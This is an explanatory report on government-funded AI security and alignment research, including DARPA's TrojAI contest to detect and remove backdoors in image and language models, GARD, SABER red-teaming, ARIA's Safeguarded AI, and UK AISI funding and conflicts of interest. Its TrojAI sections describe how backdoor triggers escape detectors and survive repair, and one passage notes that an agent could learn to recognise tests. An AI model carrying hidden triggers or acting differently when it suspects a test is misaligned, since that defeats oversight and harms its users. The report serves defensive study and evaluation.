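At first, the main measure was cross-entropy, which scores the probability of a trojan that a detector assigns to each model. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. The measure heavily penalises confident mistakes. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a trojan scores 2.3 on that model, and one that gives it a 99.9% chance scores 6.9. The teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers. In one round, a team got the best cross-entropy, 0.147, with software that answered only 0 or 0.92. Another version of its software was better at telling clean models from those with trojans but had a worse cross-entropy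 of 0.244.

The programme therefore switched to AUC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen model with a trojan a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. After the switch, teams no longer gained from adjusting their probabilities.

### How well the detectors worked

The teams converged on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave in the way a trojan would. It takes much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method, especially as models grew. These are the best results they report for trigger inversion:

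| Type of model | Best AUC in each round | Models in each test |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2020 to 2022 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 100 to 288 |
| Older language models for tasks such as judging sentiment, 2021 to 2022 | 0.92 to 0.95 | 360 to 504 |
| Models that locate objects in images, 2022 to 2023 | 0.93 to 0.96 | 144 to 185 |
| Agents in simple simulated worlds, 2023 | 1.00 | 238 to 296 |
| Models for checking Android apps, 2023 | 0.99 | 120 |
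| Models for spotting malicious network traffic, 2024 | 0.71 | 48 |
| Large language models, 2024 | 1.00 | 12 |

A detector with an AUC of 0.92 might catch 90 of every 100 models with trojans while wrongly flagging 24 of every 100 clean ones. That is a good result when half the models have trojans, as in these tests, but it is less useful when trojans are rare. If an agency scanned 10,000 downloaded models, of which 10 had trojans, the detector would find nine of them but also flag about 2,400 clean models, which someone would have to investigate.

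The perfect score on large language models comes from only 12 models. If six had trojans, a detector that misses a third of all trojans would still have about a 9% chance of catching all six. The testers also tried the four detectors with perfect scores on another 12 language models, whose triggers worked less reliably. Results varied widely, and the worst detector did roughly as well as guessing. This is a serious weakness, because an attacker might be content with a trigger that works only some of the time. In an earlier round on question-answering models, the same kind of change had lowered most detectors' AUC by less than 0.05.

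Detectors also had trouble with models unlike those they were built for. The testers ran detectors from each of three image classification rounds on the models from the other two. The detector that Arm's team wrote for one round did well on that round's models but poorly on the others, although all three rounds involved the same task. Peraton's team did better, and some of its later detectors also worked on earlier models. Combining the best detectors from all the teams lowered the cross-entropy in 10 of the first 11 rounds, so a buyer would benefit from using several.

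Detectors also raised false alarms on clean models, which can learn bad shortcuts on their own, such as relying on grass to recognise a cow. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans" because an attacker could exploit them much like planted triggers. The programme's scoring counts detecting one as a mistake, even though the buyer would want to know about the fault.

### Why removing a trojan is harder

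Throwing away an expensive model is wasteful, so the teams' task in the last rounds was to repair models instead. The testers scored each repair by multiplying the share of the trojan's success rate that it removed by the share of the model's normal performance that it kept. If a repair cuts the trojan's success rate from 80% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, the score is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675.

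On image classifiers, an SRI method cut the triggers' success rate to 7% and kept about 96% accuracy on clean images. On large language models, the best entry scored only 0.52, and the triggers still worked about 66% of the time. That score overstates the entry's success, because a clean model counts as fully repaired if it keeps its general ability. The published averages imply that nine of the 21 test models were clean, so an entry that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43. Another team cut the triggers' success rate to about 40%, but its models then scored 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, no better than guessing.

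Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing trojans is an unsolved scientific problem and that large language models are a "security crisis". The perfect detection scores do not rule out the second conclusion, because the test models had at most 9 billion parameters and most of their triggers were fairly simple. The programme did not test larger frontier models, reasoning models or AI agents, and an abstract idea or the course of a conversation can also serve as a trigger. The report recommends that organisations have a red team or certification body test models before critical use, check where the models came from and monitor them once they are running. This is sensible advice for a buyer who cannot detect every trojan or reliably remove the ones that are found.

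### GARD and the tools it left behind

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme, which ran from about 2020 to 2024, dealt with inputs designed to fool an intact model, whereas TrojAI dealt with models that someone had tampered with in advance. GARD aimed to develop defences that would work against many attacks at once, rather than one known attack, and a theory of why models are vulnerable. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the teams.

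GARD did not produce a general defence. Its most lasting results are probably its testing tools, which DARPA made public in 2021:

- Armory, from the company Two Six Technologies, runs attacks against defences under the same conditions each time, so that researchers can compare results.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a library of attacks and defences that IBM had started earlier and extended with DARPA's support.
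- APRICOT, from the non-profit MITRE, is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed deceptive patches in real places.
- Google's self-study materials let researchers practise on defences with known flaws.

These tools address a common reason for failed defences, which is that their inventors did not test them hard enough.

### SABER: testing military AI in the field

Most of this research took place in laboratories. Laboratory results could overstate the danger, because a patch that fools a camera on a bench may fail on a moving vehicle in dust and changing light. They could also understate it, because a fielded system has radios, several sensors and a crew that an attacker could exploit. According to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

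Bastian (2025), the manager of DARPA's SABER programme, presented it in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* at a proposers' day in March 2025. It targets autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years. DARPA planned to combine the winning teams into one red team instead of having them compete (*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, DARPA, 2025). The red team would take part in operational exercises and get different amounts of information about the systems under test, to show how much an attacker gains from inside knowledge. It would also have to consider several sensors at once, such as a vehicle's cameras and its laser scanner.

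That last condition matters because a vehicle could use one sensor to check another. If a deceptive input fools the camera in 40% of trials and the laser scanner independently in 10%, it fools both in 4%. In practice, though, the failures may not be independent, and a single model that combines both sensors could have its own weakness. Field trials are the best way to find out. DARPA does not appear to have published any results from the exercises or the programme's total cost.

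### AIQ: the search for guarantees

Even a thorough field trial tests an AI system only under the conditions on the day of the trial. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) programme, managed by Patrick Shafto, is testing whether mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee what an AI system will do (DARPA, 2024). One group of teams works on theory and another evaluates it on real models, according to NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*.

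As with the hospital's benchmark, a margin of error holds only for inputs like those in the test. If the air force tests a model that reads maintenance reports and then buys a new aircraft, the reports will change. A useful guarantee would have to specify how far accuracy could then fall and rest on assumptions the air force could check.

AIQ is still at an early stage. DARPA awarded SRI a contract on 15 May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). The software company Kitware has a $3.7 million contract to build an evaluation toolkit, MAGNET, and test the theorists' results, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Shafto wrote in the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, that there was "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". The talk covered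 the programme's first year and "promising avenues", which suggests that a usable guarantee is some way off.

### Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research

The UK announced its Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024, with £8.22 million of initial government funding. Its partners include the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre, the defence ministry's science laboratory Dstl, the AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. The laboratory studies how AI affects national security, including how hostile states might attack AI systems or use AI in cyberattacks.

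The partnership introduces university researchers to people who see real attacks, whom they would otherwise seldom meet. Unlike a DARPA programme, it has no public contest or numerical targets, so its progress is harder to judge. Some of its most useful findings may also be secret because they could reveal weaknesses in government systems.

### From research to acceptance tests

Armed forces use acceptance testing to decide whether a system is ready for service. In the United States, engineers first check a system against its specification. Ordinary service members then use it in realistic conditions, a stage called operational testing. A Pentagon manual of December 2024 covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A 2023 directive requires realistic tests and, in many cases, a senior review before the military fields an autonomous weapon.

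The number of trials needed to test a model grows quickly. Suppose an army wants to be 95% confident that a drone's software recognises a type of vehicle at least 90% of the time. If the software makes no mistakes, 29 independent trials are enough, because a model that was right only 90% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Testing to the same standard separately in clear weather, rain, snow and smoke takes 116 trials. If an adversary then starts painting its vehicles differently, or the maker updates the model, the army needs to repeat at least some of them.

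Research can give testers better tools. The Pentagon's AI office took over GARD's results and runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, which supplies test software to military programmes. One of its tools is a version of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox that IBM adapted for defence users. This is the clearest case of a DARPA robustness project reaching the people who test military systems. SABER could add a trained red team and a procedure for using it.

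The tools also need people to use them and someone to act on the results. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent operational testing office by about half. On 13 November 2026 the department renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office and said that existing programmes would continue (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the office then removed most of its leaders from its website. Spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for command and intelligence. The new name probably makes little difference to testing, but a commander who doubts a test result needs to know who is responsible for the system.

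The British defence ministry's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, came out in November 2024. It applies across defence, from office software to weapons, and puts into practice the ministry's five ethical principles for AI, one of which requires systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. Project teams must assess risks, plan how to test a system and keep evidence throughout its life. Riskier projects need higher-level approval.

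JSP 936 is binding within the ministry, unlike NIST's framework, which is voluntary for companies, and it affects suppliers through their contracts. But it covers too wide a range of systems to set one level of robustness for all of them. A project team must still decide, for example, how often a drone may misidentify a vehicle, and convince the approving officer that its tests are good enough. The ministry has not published how many projects have failed these checks, so it is hard to tell how strict they are.

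### What reached civilian users

Companies and universities use the open Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and anyone can download TrojAI's training models, including a set of large language models that NIST made and described in *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. NIST also gained experience of running other people's software on secret test data, and its AITE platform for testing models works in much the same way. However, Reese and colleagues say they had hoped for more involvement from outside researchers.

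The detectors are harder to reuse. Many early ones learned from hundreds of similar models, some with trojans and some without, and nobody has made such a set of tumour-finding models for hospitals. Detectors also generally need the model's parameters. Kristopher Reese, the programme's manager, told AFCEA, a defence technology association, that the researchers had assumed access to them. A hospital that rents a model over the internet does not have that access. A later method scanned three of OpenAI's models through the company's public service, so this limit may not be permanent, but three models are too few to establish how well the method works.

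No civilian standard appears to require buyers to scan a model for trojans, which is probably right for now given how often detectors raise false alarms. Standards bodies could more easily require developers to record where a model and its training data came from. Those records would help even when a detector finds nothing.

Secrecy limits what else civilian developers can learn from defence research. If SABER finds that a deceptive input defeats a drone, publishing the details would help an enemy, and the National Security Agency's classified tests of frontier models raise a similar problem. But a civilian delivery drone may use the same cameras and similar software. DARPA could warn the makers of such drones privately, or publish how often attacks succeeded and which types of defence helped, without naming the military system.

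## Civilian research programmes and the budgets of government institutes

Civilian funders have less reason for secrecy than defence agencies, and much of their funding is open to any researcher with a good idea. They fund research in four main ways, and several governments use more than one.

A government can do research in-house, as NIST and UK AISI do. Staff can work on confidential models and change direction quickly, but the government has to compete with AI companies to hire them. Alternatively, a funder can publish a topic and invite outside researchers to propose projects. An open call reaches people the government would never employ, but the funder has little control after making the awards.

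Governments, companies and charities can also pool their money and choose projects together. This raises more than any one member could afford, but some donors may have an interest in the findings. A mission agency instead gives a programme director a budget and a goal, and lets the director start, redirect or stop projects. DARPA works this way, and Britain copied the model for its civilian Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The method is fast but relies heavily on the director's judgement.

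### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a pooled fund, on 30 July 2025. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. For a hospital's booking agent, the first question concerns permissions and monitoring that would stop it from leaking records, and the second concerns training it never to try. The agenda divides these questions by discipline so that an economist or a mathematician with no background in AI safety can find a suitable problem.

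The fund started with over £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and investment from private funders for start-ups. The first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, two British public funders, the AI company Anthropic and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government and other donors joined later, and the total reached £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of it. The announcements do not give figures for the other companies or make clear whether the total includes Amazon's credits.

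Researchers had six weeks to apply, as the timetable in UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* shows. The selection then went as follows, according to UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*:

1. More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries.
2. The institute assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, the likelihood of usable results and the team's ability. It shortlisted 101.
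3. Shortlisted teams worked with the institute's staff on their plans and budgets, and on how the research was supposed to reduce risk.
4. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals and chose 60.

About 7.5% of applicants succeeded, but nearly 60% of those on the shortlist did, so most rejections came at the first stage. That stage relied on short expressions of interest, which probably favoured people who already knew how to write for this field. The average award was about £450,000, so funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals would have cost roughly another £18 million.

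When the UK AI Security Institute announced the awards in early 2026, it said a second round would open that summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grant programmes. Researchers who turned down other work to prepare for a summer deadline will have lost income, and a field that depends on short grants has trouble keeping people.

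Three of the funded projects give an idea of the range:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The system also records where its information came from. It might store "a forum user wrote that this drug is safe" instead of "this drug is safe".
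- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. One of their topics is what an AI system should remember. An agent that forgets each session, for example, could not learn from experience which situations are usually tests.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying how training settles on one model out of the many that would fit the data. Ordinary training resembles a ball that rolls downhill and loses energy until it stops in some valley, and nobody can easily predict which. Their method keeps the ball's energy constant, so that its chance of being in any region follows a known formula. They will test whether this works for larger models and whether it helps to steer training towards safer ones.

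The institute described all three as plans and does not appear to have published results from them yet. The Stanford project will be the easiest to judge because researchers can test its predictions about training at a larger scale, while it is less clear what would count as failure for a framework about incentives.

### Safeguarded AI: a guarantee in three parts

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million, about twice that of the Alignment Project. In the programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argued that tests and red-teaming can reveal a problem but provide very little confidence when they find none. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wanted a mathematical guarantee covering every plausible condition in which a system might operate.

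*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, defines the three components of such a guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification as long as the world model is right.

Suppose an AI system controls a large battery on the electricity grid:

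1. World model: each hour, the battery's charge changes by the amount the controller orders, plus or minus a surprise of up to 5 percentage points because demand is unpredictable.
2. Specification: the charge must always stay between 10% and 90%.
3. Proof: this controller always orders a move halfway back to 50%. If the charge is between 20% and 80%, it is at most 30 points from the middle. The controller cuts that to 15 and the surprise adds at most 5, so the charge ends the hour at most 20 points from the middle. It is still between 20% and 80%, and the same reasoning applies to the next hour and every one after it.

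A battery that starts in that range will therefore never break the specification. Test runs could not establish this, because there are infinitely many possible sequences of surprises. But the proof assumes that surprises never exceed 5 points. If a power station fails and causes a 30-point surprise, a charge of 80% could become 50 + 15 + 30 = 95%. The error would be in the world model rather than in the proof.

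Real controllers are often neural networks, and nobody can write such a proof for them by hand. Dalrymple's plan was to have frontier AI models help experts write the world model and then search for a proof. A small, verified program would check the proof, so people would not need to trust the AI that found it. They would still need to audit the world model and the specification carefully.

The specification can be as hard to write as the model. One of Dalrymple's examples requires the AI system to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This sensibly excludes harm that would have happened anyway, but somebody must still define harm mathematically and decide that 1 in 10,000 is low enough.

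### How and why ARIA changed the plan

The original programme had three strands. One would build the tools for writing models and checking proofs. Another, worth £18 million, would fund a non-profit to train AI systems that could use the tools. The third would apply them to physical systems such as electricity grids and clinical supply chains. Dalrymple hoped that success would persuade governments and companies to use very powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" of this kind.

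In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million strand. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so a specialised team was likely to spend years building abilities that commercial models would soon have. Dalrymple had already expected to reject every bid, and when ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, Dalrymple and the chief executive quickly agreed. The deadline for bids was close, and ARIA had funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing them.

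ARIA then moved the applications strand to cybersecurity and dropped a planned second call for physical systems, although existing projects could finish. Nora Ammann took over as director and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis for ARIA of May 2026, says the £18 million went to the tools. It also gives a political reason for the new direction, which is that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI instead. The thesis adds that events had disproved the old plan's assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

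The decision to stop the training strand looks right, and a conventional grant programme would probably have taken much longer to make it. But the new plan avoids the hardest part of the old one. A world model of software can be nearly complete because a program's rules are written down in full, whereas a model of a power grid has to include weather, ageing equipment and people. If the cybersecurity projects succeed, they will make valuable software safer, but they will be weak evidence that anyone can write an adequate model of a hospital.

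ARIA's cybersecurity plan has a good precedent. In DARPA's HACMS programme, formally verified software withstood sustained red-team attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. The problem then was that experts took a very long time to write proofs, which AI might speed up. In the current call, ARIA asks teams to build critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate red team attacks each system. This design is sound because the red team can find flaws in the assumptions behind the proofs.

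Results so far are mostly preparatory. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory projects in fields such as probability and logic, several of them now closed. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is testing solutions with companies. ARIA has not yet named the cybersecurity teams from its first call under the new plan, and they will have little time because the programme ends in 2027.

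### Other grant programmes

UK AISI also makes smaller grants. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund with awards of up to £200,000 for work on misuse, human oversight and the protection of critical systems. An earlier £8.5 million programme, announced in 2024, covered "systemic" safety, meaning the effects of AI on institutions and infrastructure. These programmes are separate from the AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which supports the market for outside checks.

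The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main funder of university computer science in the United States. In 2023 it started the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, and the first awards totalled $10.9 million for 11 projects. The funders asked researchers to support their safety claims with mathematical or experimental evidence, including for conditions the designers had not foreseen. NSF also funds work on attacks and defences through its Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace programme. The agency's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists both this programme and AI among its foundation-wide investments.

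The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed DARPA to lead a programme with CAISI and NSF on interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs), control, and robustness to attack. It also called for a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems. The plan set no budget or deadline for either. The focus areas NIST described for CAISI in March 2026 included the secure deployment of American AI, its adoption at home and abroad, and competition with China, but not interpretability or control.

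Larger American sums are going to the use of AI in science rather than to research on whether AI is safe. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that the White House's science adviser announced the money while acknowledging that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. NIST joined the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up science with AI, through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). Researchers may find it easier to get money for building another diagnostic model than for making one robust to new scanners.

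The EU funds this work mainly through its Horizon research programmes, which pay groups of universities and companies in several countries. ELSA, a network led by the German research centre CISPA that started in 2022, works on robustness guarantees, private and secure learning, and human oversight. An earlier network, TAILOR, studied how to combine machine learning with logical reasoning to make AI more trustworthy. A separate EU programme has helped pay for testing facilities in four sectors, including health, where the maker of the scan model could try it on realistic data before selling it. Networks of this size train researchers and share methods well, but they spread their money over many partners, so it is hard to trace a particular advance to the grant.

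Canada's institute does much of its work through research grants run by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. These grants funded four Canadian researchers within the Alignment Project, two of them from the Alberta institute Amii (2026). Singapore's institute is based at a university, so research is a natural part of its work. Japan's is in a government agency for information technology and concentrates on guidance and testing. Australia's institute, the newest of the four, was among the later contributors to the Alignment Project.

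### What the institutes have to spend

Funding for AI institutes is hard to compare because some governments announce an annual budget, some a total for several years, and some a sum with no stated period. The table lists announced or approved amounts, not actual spending.

| Body | Money | Period | Status | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, regular funding | About £66 million | Annual | The institute's own figure from 2025 | More than 100 technical staff |
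| UK AISI, extra funding | £120 million | Not stated | Announced in October 2026 | – |
| CAISI (US; renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) | Up to $10 million | Annual, 2026 financial year | Approved by Congress as a ceiling | Not set by the appropriation |
| All of NIST's AI research and measurement | At least $55 million | Annual, 2026 financial year | Approved by Congress as a minimum | Not set by the appropriation |
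| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years | Announced in 2024 | Small core; much research goes to outside teams |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | To set up the institute | Announced in late 2025 | Recruiting in 2026 |
| Singapore AISI | S$50 million | Multi-year | Announced in 2022 for the university centre that hosts it | Shared with the centre |
| Japan AISI | No comparable figure | – | – | About 30 in late 2025, with plans to double |
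| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | – | – | More than 125, for all its duties |

The £120 million is the largest new sum. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says it will pay for testing, research and the development of technical standards. It would add £40 million a year if spread over three years, about 60% of the institute's regular funding, or £24 million a year over five. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) puts the full Budget package for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million, so the institute gets about a sixth of the total.

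The American testing centre, still called CAISI when Congress last funded it, has a much smaller and less certain budget. For the 2026 financial year, which ended in September, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion. The statement accompanying the law, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million to expanding that work through the centre. A letter from members of the House, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), describes the $10 million as allocated to the centre, but the words "up to" would allow NIST to give it less.

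At recent exchange rates, UK AISI's regular funding is almost nine times CAISI's $10 million ceiling. The difference in capacity is smaller, because CAISI can borrow specialists from the rest of NIST and from other agencies, while UK AISI also has to pay for computing and grants. Still, $10 million would be a small budget. If a senior machine learning researcher costs the government $300,000 a year in salary and overheads, 20 of them would cost $6 million, leaving $4 million for testing and everything else.

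Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its funding bills on 12 November, but Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that negotiations over amounts and conditions continue. A temporary law is keeping the government open until 11 December. Such laws generally hold agencies to the previous year's funding level and prevent them from starting new programmes. Roll Call reported that the House bill to give the centre a legal basis would also authorise funding for it, but a separate law would have to provide the money.

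Small institutes have to buy or borrow expertise. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, argues that CAISI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office all need outside help just to carry out their basic duties. The AI Office put about €9 million of testing work out to tender in 2025 for this reason. Founders Pledge made five grants in the first half of 2026, some to strengthen testing of frontier models and others to help the institutions that rely on such tests survive political change. The charity has an interest in finding gaps for donors to fill, but the institutes' budgets support its claim.

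### Company money and company staff

OpenAI paid for about a fifth of the Alignment Project, and UK AISI also tests OpenAI's models. The British government's new AI Biosecurity Lab will depend on companies even more. HM Treasury says the lab will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Credits cost a company less than their face value because it sets the price, and researchers can spend them only on that company's products. A laboratory that has built its work around one supplier's models may hesitate to publish something the supplier would dislike.

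Donors to a government research programme can affect which questions get asked, so their influence rarely requires anyone to suppress a result. The Alignment Project funds research on technical ways to make powerful AI safe. This work is valuable, and AI companies would like it to succeed. A company would have less reason to contribute to research on a question such as whether it should stop training larger models. The bias does limited damage as long as other public funds pay for that kind of research, but most governments have few such funds.

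The case for accepting the money is that it pays for research that would otherwise not happen. The awards went to independent researchers, and pooling donations makes it harder for one donor to choose favourites. The work also differs from an audit, because a general method for predicting how training turns out helps a donor's competitors as much as the donor.

The field is also small, so the same people appear in several roles. Bengio sat on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and LawZero, which he founded, received a grant. Other members of the board included a Google DeepMind scientist and Zico Kolter, a professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. None of this is evidence of favouritism. In its account of the selection, the institute says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and it does not mention the advisers. But it does not name the moderation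 board's members there or explain when they had to withdraw from a decision. Most public research councils have rules on this, and the institute could easily publish the ones it used.

Hiring from AI companies can also create conflicts of interest. UK AISI advertises that its technical staff include senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at both. People who have trained frontier models know where the weaknesses are likely to be, and an institute that refused to hire them would be easier to mislead. But they may have friends or shares at the company they are testing, and those who hope to return to industry have a reason to soften criticism in their reports.

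Britain and the United States both have general rules on conflicts of interest among government staff. British civil servants need permission for some jobs after they leave, and the government can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to work on a matter in which they have a financial interest, unless they get a waiver or an exemption applies. It also restricts some contacts with their old agency after they leave. These rules deal best with shares and lobbying, and have little effect on a researcher's expectations of a later job elsewhere. Strict waiting periods would make it harder to recruit people who can earn several times as much outside government.

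UK AISI's published work does not appear to favour its donors. The institute has reported breaking the safeguards of every system it tested, and its directors have warned the prime minister about the weaknesses of current safety methods. But it publishes only some of its findings, so outsiders cannot check whether it treats donors more leniently in the rest. It could reduce doubts about donor influence by listing each company's contribution in cash and credits, separating the staff who raise money from those who test models, and guaranteeing in its contracts that grantees may publish results a donor dislikes.

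A compulsory levy would go further. A charge of 0.1% on a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue would raise $30 million, more than four times OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project. The developer could not withdraw the money after an awkward finding, and nobody would owe it gratitude. Parliament or Congress would have to pass a law, though, and the companies that now give voluntarily would probably oppose it.
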